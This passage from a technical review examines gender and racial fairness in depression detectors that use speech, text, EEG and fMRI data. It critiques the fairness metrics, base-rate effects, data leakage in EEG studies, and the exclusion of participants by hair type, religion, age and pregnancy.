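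The published gaps imply that the 17 depressed people in the test set included eight of one gender and nine of the other. Classifying one person differently would therefore change a gap by 11 to 13 percentage points, and the difference between 0.15 and 0.31 is only slightly larger. The 0.11 gap is also doubtful, because its exact value, 0.106, cannot result from groups of eight and nine.

Other comparisons disagree in the same way. Koek (2024), in *Gender Fairness in Depression Severity Prediction using Multimodal Models*, found that text models favoured men on DAIC-WOZ and audio models favoured women. Every two-channel model was still biased, even though these biases ran in opposite directions, and none predicted severity better than text alone. On D-Vlog, Meyberg found that adding transcripts improved performance but made the results somewhat less fair. FairReFuse's plain fusion of sound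 and video narrowed the gaps on E-DAIC and made little difference to the TPR ratio on DAIC-WOZ. Jiang and colleagues (2024, *PLOS Digital Health*) compared results from remote mental health interviews by race, gender, age and education. No single channel was consistently the fairest, and adjusting the decision thresholds after training reduced the gaps but lowered F1.

Adding channels therefore has no consistent effect on gaps between women and men. Fusion can preserve a bias that the channels share or cancel biases that run in opposite directions, and developers cannot tell which will happen without testing each channel and each combination separately. Several of the smallest gaps came from detectors that gave almost everyone the same label. When Chiang and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL all three channels of E-DAIC as written measurements, it flagged 54 of 56 people as depressed and had a TPR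 gap of zero. When they added a fairness penalty to the classifiers in the table above, every version classified everyone as healthy, and the gap was again zero.

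## Studies of brain recordings

People's words, voices and facial expressions depend partly on how they want to appear. Brain activity at rest is harder to control, so some developers hope it will reveal depression more objectively. But sex, age and hair also affect brain recordings, and most of the datasets are small.

### What the recordings measure

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) uses a scanner to track blood flow, which rises and falls with the activity of nearby brain cells. According to *Systemic Racism in EEG Research*, EEG shows precisely when activity happens but only roughly where, and the reverse is true of fMRI. EEG is also much cheaper, and most research on fairness in this area uses it.

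EEG recordings for depression research typically last a few minutes, while the person sits still. The signal mixes waves of different frequencies, and many detectors use the strength of each frequency band, such as alpha (8–12 cycles per second) and beta (12–30). Others measure how closely the signals at two electrodes move together, or how irregular each signal is. *Machine Learning Approaches for Detecting the Depression from Resting-State Electroencephalogram (EEG)* (Čukić Radenković and Lopez Lopez, 2019) cites an earlier review that found that the signals look more random in depressed people. One of the studies the paper describes had only 12 patients and 12 healthy controls.

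The best-known EEG marker of depression, a difference in alpha strength between the left and right sides of the brain, has weak evidence behind it. Mähler and Reichenbach (2025), in *Beyond the label “major depressive disorder”*, describe an analysis of five datasets in which positive results for this marker were about as common as expected by chance. In their own review of 66 recent EEG studies of depression, they found that few had considered sex or age.

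### Three datasets

Kwok and colleagues ran what they describe as the first fairness evaluation of EEG depression detectors, comparing women with men in three public datasets. The last column of the table, calculated from the numbers of participants, is the share of women a perfect detector would flag divided by the share of men it would flag.

| Dataset | Participants | Depressed women | Depressed men | Perfect detector's flagging ratio |
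|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mumtaz | Patients and controls at a Malaysian hospital | 13 of 21 | 17 of 37 | 1.35 |
| MODMA | Patients and controls in Lanzhou, China | 11 of 20 | 13 of 33 | 1.40 |
| Rest | Psychology students in Arizona | 34 of 74 | 12 of 47 | 1.80 |

These datasets define depression differently. Clinicians diagnosed the patients in Mumtaz and MODMA, while the students in Rest counted as depressed if they scored 13 or more on the Beck Depression Inventory. Cavanagh, Bismark and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple Dissociations Between Comorbid Depression and Anxiety on Reward and Punishment Processing*, invited the 46 students who met this cutoff to a diagnostic interview. Of these, 11 met the criteria for current major depression, 12 had been depressed in the past, nine had never met the criteria, and 14 declined the interview.

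Thirteen of the 14 who declined were women, according to Mähler and Reichenbach's breakdown, so the choice of label changes the base rates. If the depressed group includes only the 11 students with current depression, and the 75 controls stay the same, 6 of 46 women and 5 of 40 men are depressed, or about 13% of each. A perfect detector would then flag women 1.04 times as often as men, instead of 1.80 times. An auditor using statistical parity would judge a perfect detector fair or badly biased depending on the label.

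Mähler and Reichenbach found that depressed participants in the MODMA dataset had significantly less education than the controls. A detector could therefore appear to recognise depression when it is picking up differences linked to education. None of the MODMA studies they reviewed mentioned accounting for education.

### What Kwok and colleagues found

Kwok and colleagues tested three neural networks. Deep-Asymmetry compares the strength of a frequency band between every pair of electrodes and arranges the differences as an image. GTSAN uses the strength of each band in one-second slices of the recording. 1DCNN-LSTM combines a network that finds short patterns in a signal with one that follows them over time. They report no results for GTSAN on the Rest dataset.

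The table gives results before any mitigation, with women's rates divided by men's. Kwok and colleagues divided men's rates by women's for Rest, so those ratios are inverted here. The last column is their "equalised odds" figure, which appears to be a ratio of false positive rates.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Flagging ratio | TPR ratio | FPR ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mumtaz | Deep-Asymmetry | 0.985 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
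| | GTSAN | 0.778 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.47 |
| | 1DCNN-LSTM | 0.995 | 1.12 | 1.00 | Infinite |
| MODMA | Deep-Asymmetry | 0.911 | 1.26 | 0.90 | 1.83 |
| | GTSAN | 0.984 | 1.47 | 1.06 | Infinite |
| | 1DCNN-LSTM | 0.956 | 1.60 | 1.16 | Infinite |
| Rest | Deep-Asymmetry | 0.953 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| | 1DCNN-LSTM | 0.889 | 1.69 | 1.02 | 0.68 |

Much of the algorithmic bias that Kwok and colleagues report comes from a difference in depression rates between the women and men recruited. They cite as evidence that six of the eight flagging ratios fall outside the usual 0.80–1.20 band, but a perfect detector's ratios would also fall outside it on all three datasets. On Rest, a perfect detector's ratio would be 1.80, between the two networks' ratios of 1.86 and 1.69.

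The highest ratio on MODMA, 1.60, comes mostly from the sample and partly from a lower TPR for men, since the perfect detector's ratio of 1.40 multiplied by the TPR ratio of 1.16 gives 1.62. The published scores imply that the network identified about 99% of the depressed women's data and 85% of the depressed men's, which is equivalent to missing two of the 13 men and none of the 11 women. If the network were equally good at detecting depression in both sexes, two misses would fall on the same sex about half the time.

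The 1DCNN-LSTM was 99.5% accurate on Mumtaz, so its flagging ratio should have been close to the 1.35 implied by the participant counts, but it was 1.12. This is possible only if the mix of women and men, depressed and healthy, in the test data differed from that of the 58 participants. The networks may therefore have been tested on different data even when the dataset had the same name.

Seven of the eight FPR ratios are also outside the band, but most of these detectors raised few false alarms. Deep-Asymmetry's scores on Rest imply that it flagged about 2.3% of the healthy women's data and 3.0% of the healthy men's. This gap of less than one percentage point counts as a violation because the rates are so low.

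GTSAN on Mumtaz had a much larger gap. Its scores imply an FPR of roughly 30% for men and 14% for women. This was the most serious gap in false alarms of all eight, but GTSAN's flagging ratio of 1.05 was also the closest to 1, so it looks the fairest by statistical parity. The ratio was close to 1 because the extra false alarms among men happened to offset their lower base rate of depression.

### Five mitigation methods

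Kwok and colleagues then applied Mixup, massaging (relabelling), reweighing, a penalty on gaps in error rates, and reject-option classification. None worked consistently across datasets, networks and measures. The table shows how each affected the 1DCNN-LSTM on MODMA.

| Method | Accuracy | Flagging ratio | TPR ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.956 | 1.60 | 1.16 |
| Mixup | 0.984 | 1.45 | 1.06 |
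| Massaging | 0.832 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Reweighing | 0.981 | 1.37 | 1.01 |
| Penalty | 0.949 | 1.61 | 1.15 |
| Reject option | 0.957 | 1.60 | 1.16 |

Massaging is the only method in the table that passes the test of statistical parity, which requires the network to flag women and men equally often, but it also did the most damage. Equalising the base rates in MODMA would mean relabelling the equivalent of two depressed women as healthy and two healthy men as depressed. Judging by the published scores, the TPR for men then rose from about 85% to 90%, while the TPR for women fell from about 99% to 66%, which means the network missed about a third of the depressed women's data.

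Reweighing gave the best result, raising accuracy and almost equalising the true positive rates. Its flagging ratio of 1.37 is close to a perfect detector's 1.40 but still counts as unfair under the 0.80–1.20 band. On the same dataset, reweighing cut GTSAN's accuracy from 0.984 to 0.846, so a developer would have needed to test it before relying on it.

Massaging had the most predictable effects. It lowered accuracy in all eight tests, by 1.5 to 12 percentage points. It also lowered women's true positive rate relative to men's in all six tests on Mumtaz and MODMA, where it changes some women's labels from "depressed" to "not depressed" and some men's the other way.

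The penalty sometimes widened the gap it was meant to close. With Deep-Asymmetry on MODMA, the published scores imply that the TPR fell from about 84% to 63% for women and from 93% to 84% for men, so the gap grew from about 9 points to 21. This may be because the penalty acts on the training data. A network that already classifies those data correctly has almost no gap left to correct there, even if its gap on other data is large. The published results do not test this explanation.

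Kwok and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot remove the bias, and suggest that imbalance in the datasets causes it. The imbalance does explain the flagging ratios, but those do not necessarily need correcting. Mixup and reweighing each nearly equalised the true positive rates of the 1DCNN-LSTM on MODMA without reducing its accuracy, which would be good evidence for both methods if the accuracies were reliable.

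### Does the detector recognise the illness or the person?

Accuracies up to 99.5% on datasets this small are suspicious. Each person's EEG has a distinctive pattern that stays similar from one minute to the next, as a voice does. Developers also cut each recording into many short segments to get more training examples. *Beyond Augmentation* (2026) produced 13,953 segments from the 64 people in the full Mumtaz collection. If such segments are split at random, the same person can appear in both the training and test sets, and a network can score well by recognising people, as in the speech experiments. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) calls this method of testing fundamentally flawed for clinical use.

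Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, measured how data leakage affects the detection of Alzheimer's disease, not depression. They trained a published network on recordings from 49 people with the disease and 49 people who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. When they split the recording segments at random between training and test sets, the network was 99.8% accurate. When they kept all of each person's segments in the same set, accuracy fell to 53.0%, with a confidence interval that included chance.

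They also reviewed 63 studies that had used deep learning on EEG to detect a disorder. Only 17 clearly kept the people in the training data separate from those in the test data. Of the nine studies on depression, three did so, four split the recordings by segment, and two did not make their method clear. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025) compared more than 100,000 trained models on Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease and controlling computers with brain signals. It also recommends splitting by person when the aim is to diagnose new people.

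Kwok and colleagues write that they followed splits provided by the datasets' owners, but they do not say whether the same person's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The reported accuracies cannot be the share of people classified correctly, because with 58 people the highest possible score below 100% is 98.3%. They must be calculated over segments of recordings or averaged over several runs.

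Earlier studies of the same networks give another reason for doubt. *Deep-Asymmetry* (Kang, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) introduced the network of that name. The team cut the Mumtaz recordings into four-second segments, shuffled them and then divided them into five parts. They do not mention keeping each person's segments in the same part. Their accuracy was 98.85%, close to the 98.5% that Kwok and colleagues report for the same network and collection. Brookshire and colleagues list Mumtaz and Qayyum's study, which introduced the 1DCNN-LSTM, among those that split data by segment. This does not prove that Kwok and colleagues' own tests had leakage.

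Leakage would also explain why most of the TPR ratios are close to 1 and most of the flagging ratios are close to those of a perfect detector. A detector that recognised depression would produce the same pattern, so the table cannot show whether the detector Kwok and colleagues tested did so or relied on leakage.

Detection on the Mumtaz dataset does not depend entirely on leakage. Ugail, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG*, never used the same person's recordings for both training and testing, and still reached a balanced accuracy of 93.5%. They correctly identified 98.6% of the depressed people and 88.3% of the healthy ones. Three networks that learned directly from the signal reached 86% to 91%.

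Ugail and colleagues also found that the collection reuses labels, so that "S1", for example, refers to one person in the folder of depressed participants and a different person in the folder of healthy ones. Software that treats the label as unique merges the two, which makes a proper split by person impossible. After correcting this, they had 56 usable participants, 31 of them depressed, while Kwok and colleagues had 58, 30 of them depressed.

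Ugail and colleagues' test sets each had only about 13 people, so one more error would change balanced accuracy by roughly 8 to 12 points. Dividing such a set by sex would leave about three depressed women. All participants also came from one hospital, so the results do not show how well the detector would work elsewhere.

### Larger samples and new hospitals

Accuracy usually falls when the test includes more people or more varied recordings. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Resting-State EEG Signal for Major Depressive Disorder Detection*, recorded 200 patients and 200 healthy controls at four medical centres in Taiwan. Their best model was 91% accurate in cross-validation and 84% accurate on 120 people kept out of training, while a simpler model fell from 88% to 70%. The 84% is probably too high, because they chose the number of features partly from results on those 120 people.

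*Deep learning using electroencephalogram (EEG) data for diagnosing and predicting SSRI response* combined recordings of 203 patients and 146 healthy controls from several studies in Europe and Canada. Its network correctly classified 67.5% of people it had not been trained on. It identified 68% of patients correctly and misclassified 33% of healthy controls as patients.

Wu and colleagues' data would suit a fairness test better than the three datasets that Kwok and colleagues used. The depressed and healthy groups each include 142 women and 58 men, so depression is equally common in both sexes in the data, and a perfect detector would satisfy statistical parity. Wu and colleagues argue that this matching would keep sex from affecting their findings.

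Matching stops a model from using sex as a shortcut to the diagnosis, but it does not guarantee equal error rates for women and men. Because women make up 71% of the sample, a model that classified 90% of the women and 70% of the men correctly would still be 84% accurate overall. Ruling out such a gap would require separate results for each sex.

### People missing from the recordings

Groups can also be at a disadvantage because the data include few of their members. Most EEG caps need good contact between the electrodes and the scalp, usually through a conductive gel. *Hair me out* explains that thick, curly hair can prevent this contact and weaken the signal. Researchers then lose more data from Black participants or do not recruit them.

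Data can also be lost after the recording. *Fostering inclusion in EEG measures of pediatric brain activity* warns that the software that removes noisy segments is more likely to reject data from people with braids. It also notes that researchers seldom report participant losses by race. Without those figures, researchers cannot tell how much of the gap in recruitment comes from the equipment.

Some women who wear a hijab cannot take part in an electroencephalography (EEG) study if a man fits the EEG cap. *Inclusive electroencephalography practices for Black and Muslim participation*, a tutorial written for the United Kingdom, notes that many sessions are run by postgraduate students and junior researchers, about half of whom are men.

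Caps can also fit some head shapes badly. Wu and colleagues discarded the signals from all three electrodes at the back of the head because these often came loose on their Taiwanese participants, whose heads they describe as flatter at the back. Their detector used the remaining 26 electrodes. A model trained elsewhere that relied on the three discarded electrodes would not work on their recordings.

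A fairness test does not count people whose recordings failed. Suppose a detector finds 80% of depressed people when the recording is usable, but recordings fail for 25% of people in one group and 5% in another (invented figures). An audit of only the usable recordings would find equal true positive rates. In a clinic, the detector would find 60% of the depressed people in the first group and 76% in the second.

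Better equipment and preparation can reduce racial differences in EEG data quality. *Inclusive mobile brain-body imaging achieves equivalent EEG data quality across racial groups* reports recordings of equal quality when researchers adapted their methods. It also cites a review of 700 EEG articles in which 78% of participants were White.

EEG research on depression has a different imbalance, with most participants coming from East Asia. Of the 34 studies in Mähler and Reichenbach's review that collected their own data, 23 took place in China, Taiwan or South Korea. Those countries supplied about 65% of the participants, and the United States 13%. The review lists no locations in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Most of the studies did not state their participants' ethnicity, so country is only a rough substitute for ethnicity. A detector trained on this research could be unreliable for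 Black Americans because it had learned from so few of them.

*MODMA dataset* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2020) excluded women who were pregnant, breastfeeding or taking contraceptive pills, and patients with severe suicidal tendencies. These criteria make the recordings easier to compare, but they leave out many of the women a clinic would see and some of the patients for whom a missed diagnosis is most dangerous.

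The datasets also include few older people. The students in Rest were 18 to 25 years old, and MODMA's patients were 16 to 56. Age changes the EEG signal even in healthy people, and one study in Mähler and Reichenbach's review found that detection worked better in younger participants. Kwok and colleagues did not compare age groups.

### Functional MRI

Detectors based on fMRI usually learn from functional connectivity, which measures how closely activity in pairs of brain regions rises and falls together. Hospitals use different scanners and give participants different instructions. If one hospital supplies most of the depressed participants and another most of the healthy ones, a model can learn to recognise the hospital. If the hospitals also serve different ethnic groups, the model will make different errors for those groups.

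Yamashita and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizable brain network markers of major depressive disorder across multiple imaging sites*, tried to remove the differences between hospitals before training. They trained a depression classifier on 713 people from four sites and tested it on 521 people from five others. It was about 70% accurate, similar to the EEG network that learned from several studies. This is a good test of whether a detector works with a new scanner, but it does not show whether the detector works equally well for women and men or for different ethnic groups.

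The clearest evidence on ethnicity concerns traits other than depression. Li, Bzdok and colleagues (2022) used fMRI to predict scores on a range of behavioural measures in two US datasets, one of adults and one of children (*Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity*). When White Americans made up most of the training data, prediction errors were generally higher for African Americans.

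They then trained models only on African Americans. These models predicted better for African Americans than models trained on White Americans or on equal numbers of both, but their predictions were still less accurate than those for White Americans. More balanced recruitment would therefore probably have narrowed the gap without closing it. In Rai and colleagues' Facebook study, by contrast, training on Black participants did not improve predictions for them.

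Depression detectors may behave differently, because those models predicted scores on behavioural measures rather than a clinical diagnosis. But the same failure is plausible in detectors that use functional connectivity, since they start from the same kind of data. Testing for it would require enough depressed people in each ethnic group, diagnosed by the same method and scanned at the same sites.
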